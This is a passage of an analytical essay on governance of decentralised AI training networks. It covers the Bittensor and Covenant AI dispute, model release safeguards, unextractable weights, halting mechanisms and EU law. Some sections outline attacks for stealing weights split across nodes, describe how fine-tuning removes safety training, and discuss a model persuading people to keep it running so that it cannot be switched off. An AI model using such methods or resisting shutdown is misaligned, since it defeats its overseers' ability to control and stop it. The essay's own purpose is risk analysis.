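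Dare faced accusations too. *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026), by the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz, reports that Dare sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or about $10.2 million, before the announcement. Selling first would have spared Dare a loss that fell on everyone still holding the tokens. Some members called the departure an "exit scam", according to blocmates' *Everything You Need To Know About the TAO Saga*, and Steeves accused Dare of "greed and malice". A large sale is consistent with that charge, but also with a founder who had lost faith in the network.

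TAO fell about 16% within two hours of the announcement, from $338 to $285. It recovered to $294, then fell to around $262 the next day. The fall shows how much buyers had valued Covenant AI's presence, or feared that others would sell, but it doesn't show which side was telling the truth.

Covenant AI shut down its three subnets. Steeves predicted they would be the first to run "headless", without an owner. Members can now take over a subnet through conviction locks, but it is unclear who, if anyone, has continued Covenant AI's work on these three.

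### Who holds Bittensor's administrator key?

In April 2026, the three-person Triumvirate held "sudo", Bittensor's term for the power to change its software and rules directly. In its own documentation, written before the dispute, Bittensor called this a "centralized model" and said the network had to replace it. This supports part of Dare's case without relying on Dare or on anonymous documents.

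Steeves's resignation as chief executive of the Opentensor Foundation in February helped make control look more dispersed than it was. He told members, "Not much will change", according to TAO Daily's *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation*. BlockEden.xyz claims that no central entity could override the network's decisions after he left, but Bittensor's documentation contradicts this.

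On 2 April, the foundation handed nine code repositories to a new organisation called Latent 11. They included the toolkit for building on Bittensor and the main program people use to operate it. BlockEden.xyz points out that Bittensor has only one such set of tools, whereas Ethereum, a larger blockchain, has at least five independent teams writing its core software. The handover gave Latent 11 influence over everyone who relies on the tools, but it didn't transfer the administrator key.

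The sources disagree about whether the planned system of councils is running. A copy of l0r1s's documentation describes it as "live as of June 24th, 2026", but the copy was last edited on 19 June, five days before that date. Learn Bittensor, updated on 3 August, says the system is not yet running on the main network. Bittensor's *Governance* also describes it as undeployed in mid-2026, with the Triumvirate still controlling sudo through three Opentensor Foundation keys.

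Even the upcoming upgrades in Bittensor's *Releases*, the most recent evidence, leave sudo in place. The three foundation keys therefore very probably still control the network, as they did when Covenant AI left.

The foundation also plans to dissolve, as TAO Daily reported in May. If it does so before the councils take over, three people will hold the keys with no organisation accountable to members.

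Even Bittensor's reforms have depended on the key. TAO Daily reported that a separate sudo transaction would be needed to enable subnet takeovers, and correcting the takeover threshold in August required a software upgrade. Members can therefore use conviction to replace a subnet's owner only under rules that the key's holders can change.

### What leaving can achieve

Members who lose a dispute can exit the network or fork it by continuing separately with a copy of the software, the model or both.

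When a member leaves a network, its departure puts pressure on those who stay. Within hours of Covenant AI announcing it was leaving, Steeves promised a new system of subnet ownership. TAO Times' *From crisis to conviction* describes his presentation of it on 15 April. The departure led to a reform that other members could use, but the Triumvirate kept the key, so it did not bring the reform that Dare's main complaint called for.

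Leaving puts the most pressure on a network when it is done by members who are hard to replace. A team whose model drives up the currency's price can frighten investors by leaving. But if one of Pluralis-8B's 60 outside nodes had left in protest, the Authorizer could have admitted the next one in the queue. Leaving also hurts people who had no part in the dispute. The nodes that worked on Covenant AI's subnets lost that source of income, and holders of the subnets' tokens had to either keep tokens that had fallen in price or sell them at the lower price.

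Whether a group can fork the model depends on how the network stores it. In Covenant-72B, every node held all the weights. Suppose 20 equal nodes train such a model and eight of them leave after a disagreement about data. Both groups can continue training from the same weights the next day. The eight have 40% of the computing power, so they need two and a half times as long as the full network to process the same amount of text. Covenant AI also published its checkpoints under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, so people who never took part can continue training from them too.

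Contributors to Pluralis-8B could not have run the model on their own. The slices they could hold contained 20 of its 32 layers and excluded the first and last slices, which the model needs to take in text and produce it. They would have had to ask Pluralis for the other 12 layers or train replacements.

Unextractable models would make this permanent, because contributors who can't take the weights can't fork the model. They would have to accept the majority's decisions or abandon their share of the work, so fair voting rules matter more there than in a network whose members can leave with a copy.

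Anyone can fork Bittensor by copying its public software and ledger. The fork can replace the three foundation keys, which members can't do by voting inside the network, but nobody has to buy its new coin. If a node earns 2 TAO a day at a price of $262, it receives $524. If the forked coin trades at a twentieth of that price, the same work earns about $26, and operators who rent expensive chips would soon return to the old network. Dare chose to continue the work outside Bittensor, which freed Covenant AI from the Triumvirate but left it without Bittensor's payments.

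A fork also does not have to keep the original network's rules. Dissatisfied members can leave to start a fork with better security, or one without the original's safety restrictions.

### When central control is a safeguard

A young network will have faults that nobody foresaw, and a small group can fix them faster than a large group that has to vote. Operators who can admit and expel nodes can also stop an attack before it spoils weeks of work.

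Avraham and colleagues' experiments show why expulsion matters. They made nodes fail while training a smaller model with 1 billion parameters. Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected nodes completed each round of averaging, and it recovered once the faulty nodes had gone. In Pluralis-8B, a node's own software made it quit after failing two of its last three rounds. That works for an honest owner with a bad connection, but a hostile owner could remove the rule, so the network also needs a way to expel nodes without relying on their own software.

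A central operator can also respond quickly when someone finds a problem. If auditors had found a backdoor in Pluralis-8B, they could have asked Pluralis to stop the run, restore an earlier checkpoint and refuse the attacker a new credential. In a network with no operator, they would have had to persuade dozens of owners separately.

The same powers also create risks. Anyone who stole the administrator key could change the whole network, and Bittensor warned in its older documentation that a single compromised key would allow a complete takeover. Splitting the key among three people reduces the risk of theft, but the three could still favour their friends or punish a rival. Members also cannot assume that the holders will give up the key.

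Polkadot is a useful precedent because its organisers gave up central control. They launched the blockchain with a sudo key and used it to switch on the councils and public votes. According to Polkadot, they then removed the key. Bittensor has remained under central control for much longer. Its documentation describes this control as "beneficial in bootstrapping", but the network is now seven years old and has missed its announced date for ending it.

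A network's software could disable the administrator key on a fixed date unless members vote to renew it. Key holders who can change the software could still remove this deadline, but only through a public upgrade, and members would have time to sell, leave or prepare a fork before the original date.

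## Who decides how the model is released, and what can keep it from being misused?

Members can't undo the release of a model's weights, though they can undo most decisions about training. If a new training setting makes the loss rise, for example, they can return to an earlier checkpoint and lose some work.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran only on the company's own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. If evaluators found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a better version, but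 every existing copy would keep working.

Members have good reason to require more votes to release a model than to change the training plan, because a release cannot be undone, while a model withheld by mistake can still be published later.

### Any node with a full copy can publish it

At least 70 identities contributed to Covenant-72B. Each held the whole model and could have uploaded it to a public website even if the others had voted against it. If each of 70 holders had only a 2% chance of doing so, independently of the rest, there would be a 76% chance that at least one of them would upload it.

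Threatening to destroy a leaker's deposit would do little to prevent leaks. Covenant-72B's nodes all held the same weights, so a leaked copy would not show who had leaked it. Members who leave early are also a problem, because their copies may be nearly as good as the finished model. Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B just before its final phase of training, which used little more than 1% of the text. It scored 62.5% on the MMLU exam, compared with 67.1% at the end.

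A vote against release can therefore keep the model from getting out only if no member can assemble the whole model. If any member can, the group can still set the terms of an official release but can't prevent an unofficial one.

### Open weights without conditions

Covenant AI published its model's final weights, several intermediate checkpoints and the chat version under the Apache licence. This standard software licence allows any use, including commercial use, as long as people who pass on copies keep the legal notices.

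Publishing the weights suits a project that wants outsiders to check its work, because anyone can then search them for a backdoor or continue the training. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, let independent researchers study the safety of such a system without its maker's permission.

But nobody can supervise the copies of a model once its weights are public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, filter out dangerous requests and close accounts. It can supply the same filters with open weights, but users can leave them out. Users can also change the model itself, and Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

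### Open weights with forbidden uses: BLOOM

BigScience, a volunteer project of more than 1,000 researchers, tried a compromise when it released BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, in 2022. BLOOM was trained on a French public supercomputer rather than a decentralised network, but it is relevant here because a large group without a company's chain of command had to agree on how to release a model.

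The volunteers wrote an ethical charter based on values such as inclusivity, openness and responsibility. The charter gave them shared principles but no way to control users, so they also wrote a licence. They drew its 13 forbidden uses from the charter and from their own description of what BLOOM could and couldn't do well. These include exploiting minors, giving medical advice, supporting decisions on asylum, and publishing text without saying that a machine wrote it. Anyone who shares a modified version must pass on the same restrictions.

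The list of banned uses was easier to agree on than to enforce. BLOOM's licence reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but the model's weights contain no mechanism for doing so remotely. To act on a breach, someone would have to notice it, identify the user and pay for a lawsuit. There is no well-known case of anyone doing so.

Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image generator, came out in 2022 under a licence modelled on BLOOM's, including the ban on exploiting minors. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have nevertheless become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A licence does little against people who are already committing a serious crime, but it can influence companies that want to stay within the law, and it gives hosting websites a reason to remove a harmful version.

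### A model that exists only inside the network

If members want to enforce rules on use, they have to prevent everyone, including themselves, from obtaining the full set of weights. Giving each node only some of the model's layers helps, but a node could collect the rest by repeatedly leaving, rejoining under another name and receiving different layers.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose a way to keep slices collected at different times from working together. Nodes repeatedly change the weights at the boundaries between slices, but the changes cancel out, so the whole model still gives the same answers.

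For example, a model might have two slices with one weight each. The first multiplies its input by 3 and the second multiplies the result by 4, so an input of 1 gives 12.

1. The node with the first slice picks a random factor, say 2, and sends it to the node with the second slice.
2. The first node multiplies its weight by 2 and gets 6. The second divides its weight by 2 and gets 2. An input of 1 still gives 12.
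3. Both nodes delete the factor.
4. They repeat this every 30 seconds. With a factor of 5, the weights become 30 and 0.4. With a factor of 0.5 after that, they become 15 and 0.8. The model still gives 12.

Suppose an attacker copied the first slice after the first change, when its weight was 6, and the second slice after the third change, when its weight was 0.8. Their product is 4.8 instead of 12. To repair the model, the attacker must multiply that product by both missing factors, 5 and 0.5. The attacker's own node received the 0.5, but the other nodes have deleted the 5.

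If the attacker had missed only one change, it would have known the one factor it needed, so newcomers must wait for two changes, or one minute, before they receive a slice.

In a real model the factor is a matrix T, a square table of numbers. If V stands for the last weights of one slice and U for the first weights of the next, the nodes replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, and the product stays the same:

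$$(VT)(T^{-1}U) = VU$$

For Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models tested, T contains about 4.2 million numbers, far too many to guess. Long and colleagues mostly use random rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and so keep rounding errors small.

### How hard is it to steal?

Language models have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The weights that the method places on these shortcuts depend on the changes at both ends of a slice. An attacker therefore can't match neighbouring slices one pair at a time and has to obtain all of them within three consecutive changes. If the attacker controls a share p of the nodes, and the network has S slices with R copies of each, the chance of success over n changes is roughly

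$$P \approx (n-2)(3pR)^S$$

Suppose the attacker has 1% of the nodes, and the model has 20 slices with five copies of each. If the network reassigns nodes at random every 30 seconds but never changes the weights, the attacker has an 88% chance of collecting every slice within 50 minutes. If it also changes the weights, the chance over a year is about 3.5 in 100 billion.

The protection is much weaker with more copies of each slice. With 50 copies instead of five, the attacker has a 55% chance of succeeding within an hour, according to the exact version of the formula. In practice nodes would keep their slices for longer, as Long and colleagues recommend, which makes the attack much slower. Still, adding copies to train faster also gives an attacker more places to get in.

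Members who collude don't need to wait. If one holder of each slice shares it at the same moment, the slices fit together. Pluralis-8B had eight copies of its first slice, 16 of its last and about 15 of each of the five in between. If a fifth of the nodes in such a network secretly worked together and had been placed at random, there would be about a 70% chance that they held every slice at once. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that any attacker controls only a small share of the nodes. The second assumption matters far more here, because colluders could probably assemble the whole model even if 80% of the nodes were honest.

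An attacker could also calculate the missing factors. If the same text passes through a boundary twice, the attacker can compare the activations and work out the matrix that turns one set into the other. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the network sends each text along a random route. An attacker who controls an earlier slice could instead send the same false activations both times, but Long and colleagues expect other nodes to notice that these look abnormal.

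They don't consider an attacker who is also a customer. A customer could submit the same long text repeatedly until it reached the right nodes, and each submission would look like any other request. For a model as wide as Llama 3.2 1B, a few thousand tokens might be enough. Nobody has tested this attack, but a network that sells access to strangers would have to defend against it.

### What the tests found

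Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes each to Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, perplexity rose by less than 0.01. With 16-bit numbers, which many operators use to save memory, errors built up until the models became useless. Operators can prevent this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights on disk, applying every change to that copy, and loading a rounded version into the chip. At one change every 30 seconds, 10,000 changes cover about three and a half days. Longer service looks feasible because the theoretical limit on the error grows only in proportion to the number of changes.

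The method added about 3% to response time, 0.1% to traffic and 10% to memory use when the models were answering requests. In tests on three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, it added 1.6% to training time, and the final loss stayed within 0.01 of the normal result.

Long and colleagues also tried to repair a stolen model by further training. They treated each layer of Llama 3.2 1B as a separate slice and joined slices from different times. The result was no better than a model with random weights. Training it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing needed to reach the same level from scratch, and reaching 17 took about 80%.

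That is a strong deterrent only if the model was expensive to train. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, INTELLECT-1's 112 H100 chips could do 60% of Pluralis-8B's training in about five days. The 60% may also be too high for a network with larger slices. Pluralis-8B's 32 layers were split at only six boundaries, so a thief would have far fewer mismatches to repair, for a model of that depth, than in the test.

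All these tests ran on single machines. The method works with optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights) that store only an average of past gradients. It does not yet work with AdamW, the optimizer used in Pluralis-8B, the largest run of its kind. AdamW also stores an average of the squared gradients, and squaring removes the plus and minus signs needed to transform that average correctly. Avraham and colleagues describe unextractable models as an extension of their system and don't report using one in the run.

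### Withholding weights also keeps out inspectors

If the method works, the network controls every use of the model. It can charge for access and pay the contributors, which gives fractional ownership its value. It can also refuse customers, filter requests and withdraw a faulty version. Customers can't fine-tune away the model's safeguards, but they may still find prompts that get around them. They can also train their own model to imitate its answers, as researchers have already done with translation systems.

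These powers protect the public only if the people who hold them are willing to use them. A network funded by fees loses money whenever it refuses a customer, and a majority could decide to serve anyone who pays.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the weights also hinders safety evaluations, and warn that it could help people run harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behaviour together and publish the results continuously. That would catch open misbehaviour, but a backdoor planted during training could stay hidden until someone used its trigger.

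Members could instead let a few auditors assemble a complete copy on an isolated machine, study it and delete it. Contributors would have to trust the auditors with the full model, but it is easier to vet three auditors than 70 anonymous participants, and the auditors could use the scanning methods that need access to the weights. The network would have to agree on this before training, because members who expect to earn money from the model may later refuse to hand over their slices.

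### Which safeguards survive publication?

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any open model. Developers can only try to make that harder. How well each safeguard works also depends on whether members already have the weights when the network applies it.

| Safeguard | After someone fine-tunes the published weights | If every node already holds the model |
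|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Can last when it removes a whole field of knowledge | Protects every checkpoint from the start |
| Safety training | Fine-tuning removes it easily | Members can go back to an earlier checkpoint |
| Independent test with a pass mark | Informative only if the testers fine-tune the model too | A model that fails is already on members' machines |
| Staged access | Has no further effect | Any member can skip the stages |

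**Safety training** teaches a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can remove this behaviour, and even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens it. Covenant AI published checkpoints of Covenant-72B from before its chat training, so an attacker could have started from one of those instead of removing whatever restraint the later training had added.

**Filtering the training data** keeps the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons. The models resisted relearning the subject during as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

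Casper and colleagues note, however, that a filter had little effect when another team tried the approach on gpt-oss. They conclude from the 2025 studies that filtering has a lasting effect when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, but that it doesn't reliably prevent toxic language, make a model refuse harmful requests or remove a narrow scientific topic. It is also unclear how to filter a subject such as computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

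O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data using less than 1% of the computing that training took. At that rate, filtering for Covenant-72B, whose 6,190 rounds would have lasted about 91 days without a pause, would have taken less than a day of the network's time. But their filter saved computing by accepting more mistakes, and it removed many harmless documents. Members may also discover only at the end of a run that a filter has failed, and would then have to start again.

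Gauntlet lets nodes in an open network train on extra text, so a node could put back documents that the filter had removed. An exact replay of the node's work would expose this.

**An independent test** needs a pass mark that members agree on before they know the result. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions about dangerous biology with four possible answers each, so guessing would score about 25%, and the model must score below 30%. The finished model scores 27% and seems safe to publish, but it scores 52% after the testers fine-tune it on scientific papers, as an attacker might. Only the second score reflects what people could do with the open weights. Members also have to agree on how much fine-tuning the testers may do, since no model will pass with unlimited fine-tuning.

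When every node holds the whole model, members have to test it during training, because a test at the end can stop only the official release. If they test each checkpoint and stop training as soon as the score approaches the limit, nobody gets a more capable version from the network. The testers should also receive a fixed fee in ordinary money, because payment in a coin that rises in value when the model is released gives them a reason to pass it.

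**Staged access** means opening the model to a small group, then to the public through the network, and publishing the weights last, if at all. At each stage the developers can look for unexpected uses and change their plans. Staged access is practical only if members can't publish the model themselves, so it suits an unextractable model much better than one like Covenant-72B.

### What the existing networks published

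The reports on the two 2026 runs contain no safety tests. Covenant-72B's chat version was tested on 13 benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics, common sense and following instructions. None measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests or how much it could help someone make a weapon. Lidin and colleagues list the chat training data as conversations, code, mathematics, science, competitive programming and tasks for AI agents, and don't mention training the model to refuse requests.

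The model card for Pluralis-8B, included in Avraham and colleagues' report, lists the design, training settings, data and final loss, but no safety tests or licence for the weights. The model was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational content. That selection probably removed much abusive text, but a clear explanation of dangerous chemistry could pass a filter that favours educational pages.

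These omissions probably did little harm, because Covenant-72B performs about as well as open models from 2023, and anyone looking for a dangerous assistant could already download a stronger one. Avraham and colleagues say they wanted to test their training system, not to produce a leading model. The same omissions would be much riskier in a network that caught up with the best open models, which are only six to twelve months behind the leading closed ones, according to estimates that Casper and colleagues cite.

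Testing during a run would not require a new organisation. Pluralis already measured its model's accuracy on standard benchmarks during training and showed the results on a public dashboard, to which it could have added a safety test.

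## Can a network that nobody controls be stopped?

A company can stop its model by turning off its servers. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long argues that a decentralised network may have no equivalent off switch, and calls this the approach's most significant long-term risk. The model keeps running as long as enough nodes stay online to hold all of it. To stop it, the nodes' owners would have to withdraw their machines at about the same time.

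The number of nodes needed to keep the model running depends on how it is divided among them. In Covenant-72B, every node held the whole model, so one node would be enough. Pluralis-8B had about 99 nodes at its busiest, each holding one of the model's seven slices. If half the nodes in such a network left at random, the chance that the rest still held every slice would be more than 99%. If nine in ten left, it would be about 15%. But if all eight nodes with the first slice left, the model would stop until someone restored that slice from a saved copy.

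Members lose income by leaving, and newcomers can take their places. Suppose a network pays $2,000 a day, split equally among 20 nodes, and each node costs $80 a day to run, leaving its owner a daily profit of $20. If ten owners leave because they think the model is dangerous, the other ten receive $200 each and their profit rises to $120, which also makes joining more attractive. Profits rise this way only if the total payment keeps its value. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) reports that when Covenant AI left Bittensor and sold its subnet tokens, the tokens' price fell by as much as 40% almost at once.

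Long also considers a model that persuades people to keep supplying it with computers. Such a model would need only the ability to influence people, not self-awareness. Long adds that better verification of nodes' work would remove one way outsiders might halt a dangerous training run.

### Training, use and copies

People who fear a model may want to end its training, prevent its use or recall every copy. Ending training is usually easiest, because it needs many chips that keep exchanging updates. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The gap is smaller in existing networks, but any one of Covenant-72B's participants could still run the finished model alone.

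Kryś and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting a model's use. Even when its weights are public, serving it to large numbers of people takes specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres and cost more than most people can afford. Authorities can therefore act on the data centres. A true peer-to-peer network could remove that option by having its members share the work of answering requests. Barnett expects that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Which view is right depends partly on the harm, because millions of fraudulent phone calls would take a lot of computing, while one set of instructions for a weapon would take very little.

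Nobody has a reliable way to recall copies of a model. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single disk, and ordinary training leaves checkpoints on many machines. Barnett points out that even if every owner deleted the model, they could not prove they had done so. An unextractable model would be easier to destroy because deleting every copy of one slice would disable it, but an owner could still secretly keep a backup.

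### Would these networks still make AI safer?

Long concludes that decentralised networks would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI, despite the No-Off Problem. The argument depends on weaker competition, shared control, public methods, and weights that nobody can extract.

Long argues that companies neglect safety because they fear that rivals will get ahead. On this argument, if a network pooled more computing power than any company owned, companies would gain more by joining it than by racing each other. But Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because they can quickly adopt any technique that improves decentralised training and can afford chips with very fast memory. This memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

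Networks can also race to build larger models. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a new team took over Templar, the subnet that trained Covenant-72B, after Covenant AI left. The team renamed it Teutonic and announced a model 14 times larger for May 2026, while US regulators were reviewing a proposed investment fund that would hold Bittensor's currency. The article calls the project a research problem with a "marketing-grade deadline". Long blames the same kind of pressure for companies' unsafe decisions.

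Shared control means that many owners must agree before anyone can change the model for a harmful purpose. Kryś and colleagues think cheap, collectively owned models could also help people and countries avoid losing economic and political power. But shared control makes the model harder to shut down. If every change needs 60% of the votes, members with 41% can block a shutdown as well as a harmful change.

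Long uses AI tutors to illustrate the benefit of public methods. If most pupils learn from a few companies' models, those companies will influence what the pupils believe, and outsiders can't see how. In a network, anyone could inspect the training data. But publishing methods also helps other developers train dangerous models. Barnett lists research on efficient distributed training, including work by Covenant-72B's developers, among the trends that could leave governments unable to restrain AI.

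Long also expects unextractable weights to stop people from removing a model's safeguards. But Covenant-72B's weights are public, and Pluralis-8B's operator could assemble the whole model, so neither model has unextractable weights.

The main difficulty is that networks can reduce racing only if they overtake the big companies, but people would most need to be able to stop a network that had the world's most capable model. While networks lag behind, they do little to reduce racing, and an unstoppable one adds little danger. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging networks by marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what already exists. If networks stay well behind the leading models and society can develop good enough defences, governments may not need to intervene.

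### An order with one recipient

On 12 June 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could stop a model run by one company. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. About five hours after the order arrived, ABC News published *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

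The stop was also reversible. The government relaxed the controls at the end of June, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

A model that can be switched off this easily can be switched off even when the reasons are disputed. Anthropic complied before the dispute was settled, though it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had found a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

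A network like Covenant-72B would have had no single recipient for the same order. Covenant AI could have ended the official run, but the participants could have kept the weights. Nobody could have enforced a ban that applied only to foreigners, because people can join a permissionless network without giving their nationality or even their names.

### Where today's networks could be halted

Existing networks are easier to stop than the one Long imagines, because they still depend on a few people and services. In July 2024, Bittensor's operators halted its blockchain after a thief took about $8 million using keys stolen through a false version of Bittensor's software. According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), the Opentensor Foundation noticed unusual transfers 20 minutes after the thefts began. Fifteen minutes later, it put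 the validators behind a firewall so that no node could connect to the chain. When The Block published its report, the chain had processed no transactions for about 35 hours.

The foundation stopped only the ledger, so members could have kept training a model on their computers during the halt, but they could not have collected new payments.

Cutting off payments for longer would drive many owners away. Bittensor's investors can cut off payments to a single subnet by selling its tokens. Gaspar explains that when the network is full and a new subnet registers, the network removes the subnet with the lowest average token price among those at least four months old. But some nodes may keep working without pay. In April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of the rewards meant for working nodes.

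Other services could halt a run more directly. If Covenant-72B's validator had stopped selecting updates, nodes could have trained alone but would have had no agreed list of updates to merge. Withdrawing Cloudflare's storage or Pluralis' credentials could also have halted the runs that relied on them.

A network may recover after its maintainers leave. BlockEden.xyz reports that members restarted Covenant AI's three subnets from public code, without a central operator. If so, newcomers replaced those who left, as Long predicted. The report is weak evidence, though, because BlockEden.xyz sells blockchain services. The company also says that Covenant-72B's participants used home internet connections, which seems unlikely given that each used eight data-centre chips.

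### Building in a way to stop

Before training starts, members could agree on a way to stop it. Most of the evidence on how such arrangements work comes from blockchains. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, studied 52 emergency interventions, mostly responses to thefts. Small groups of key holders typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes and councils in 60 to 90 minutes, while votes took days or weeks.

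| Design | How fast it acts | Who could abuse it | Does a fork escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause vote | Days to weeks | Large voters, by blocking a pause that would cost them money or threatening one to get their way | Yes, if the members who leave have the weights |
| Emergency council | About an hour or more | Council members, or anyone who steals their keys | Yes, if the members who leave have the weights |
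| Permission that expires, checked by software | When the current permission runs out | Whoever issues the permissions | Yes, by deleting the check |
| Permission that expires, checked by the chip | When the current permission runs out | The governments or companies that issue them | Only on chips without the feature |
| Automatic halt after a failed test | At the next test | Whoever writes or runs the test, or can make the model fail it | Yes, by deleting the test |

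A **pause vote** is too slow for an emergency but can decide what happens afterwards. In May 2025, thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Validators froze $162 million of it by refusing to process transactions from two addresses. Holders of 90.9% of the stake then voted for a software change to recover the frozen money. The Sui Foundation abstained to stay neutral.

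A training network could divide the job in the same way. For example, members with 20% of the votes could pause a run for 24 hours, but a longer pause would need a majority. To prevent a hostile minority from pausing the run every day, the rules could let each member support only one 24-hour pause a month.

An **emergency council** acts sooner, but members have to trust it all the time, even if it never uses its power. Elem and Talmon put this trade-off into a formula. With only one kind of emergency, the expected cost is

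$$C = K + p\,(T D + B)$$

Here K is the harm from the trust lost by giving someone the power, p is the chance of an emergency, T is the time it takes to contain it, D is the damage per hour, and B is the disruption the stop itself causes.

Suppose an emergency does $1 million of damage an hour, and stopping the network costs $1 million in lost work. A council can stop it in an hour and a half, but having one costs $2 million a year in lost trust. A vote has no such cost but takes a week. If the chance of an emergency is 5% a year, the expected yearly cost is about $2.1 million with the council and $8.5 million with the vote. The vote is cheaper only if the chance is below about 1.2%.

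Elem and Talmon warn that nobody can measure these costs precisely. The formula also assumes that damage builds up steadily, but if a member publishes a dangerous model in the first hour, a council can't undo that by stopping the network an hour later.

*Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a specification for another blockchain, still treats the main safeguards against abuse as open questions: how to limit a council's powers, when those powers should expire, how members could revoke them, and how members should review the council's actions after a crisis.

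A network whose nodes need **permissions that expire** will stop unless the issuer keeps renewing them. Pluralis-8B's short-lived credentials already worked this way. If credentials lasted 24 hours and their expiry times were evenly spread, half the nodes would drop out within 12 hours of the issuer refusing to renew them. The issuer could demand money for renewals, and a healthy run would also stop if the issuer lost its key.

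It matters whether a network's permission to run expires or the power to stop it does. Balancer, a currency exchange run by software, gave its operators the power to pause its pools of money for a limited time. When thieves attacked in November 2025, that power had expired for some older pools, so nobody could pause them. The team paused newer pools, which limited the loss. Elem and Talmon recommend keeping such powers until the software has passed specific security checks, and requiring councils to seek regular renewal.

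Owners can delete a check from software, so some researchers want to build such checks into chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to slow a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Whoever controlled the licences could use them against other countries. Requiring several governments to agree would reduce that danger, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

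An **automatic halt** doesn't require anyone to have the courage or time to act. For example, the software could stop training when a checkpoint scored too high on a test of dangerous knowledge. If the test ran daily for 90 days and wrongly failed a safe model 1% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 60%. Requiring two failures in a row would cut this to about 1%, if the errors were independent, but would delay a justified halt by a day.

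Someone might also trigger the halt deliberately, for instance by training the model on the knowledge the test checks for. MakerDAO, a lending system run by software, has abandoned its emergency shutdown feature. Elem and Talmon cite the risk of malicious triggering as one reason such features are hard to maintain.

Forks are a bigger problem for training networks than for blockchains. After a large theft in 2016, most users of the Ethereum blockchain adopted a version that reversed it, while opponents continued the original as Ethereum Classic. Members of a blockchain usually have a strong reason to follow the majority, because a minority's coin is worth little. But a model gives the same answers on a fork as on the original network, so a group that has the weights and can find paying customers doesn't need the rest of the network.

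## What can law and regulators reach?

Laws apply to people and organisations, so a regulator has to work out who is responsible for a training network before it can fine anyone or order the training to stop. For the training runs of 2025 and 2026, that is usually the company that organised them. If a network had no organiser, regulators would have to treat its members as a group, pursue them one by one, or turn to the businesses that supply its chips, servers and money.

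### Who is the provider under EU law?

The European Union's AI Act places the main duties for a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, on its "provider". The provider is the person, company or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere and may give the model away.

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act, when several people or organisations build a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, but it might be the consortium itself, depending on the case. A website that only hosts the files is not the provider.

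By this reasoning, Covenant AI is probably the provider of Covenant-72B, since it prepared the training text, managed the run and published the model. Owners who only contributed computing power probably are not providers. If a network had no coordinator, the group as a whole might count as an "other body" under the Act, but the guidelines don't explain how the Commission would collect a fine from such a group.

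A group that forks a model can also become a provider. The Commission's test is whether the group's own training used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Covenant-72B, passing that threshold would mean training on roughly another 370 billion tokens. The new provider's duties would cover only its own changes.

### What open-source projects still owe

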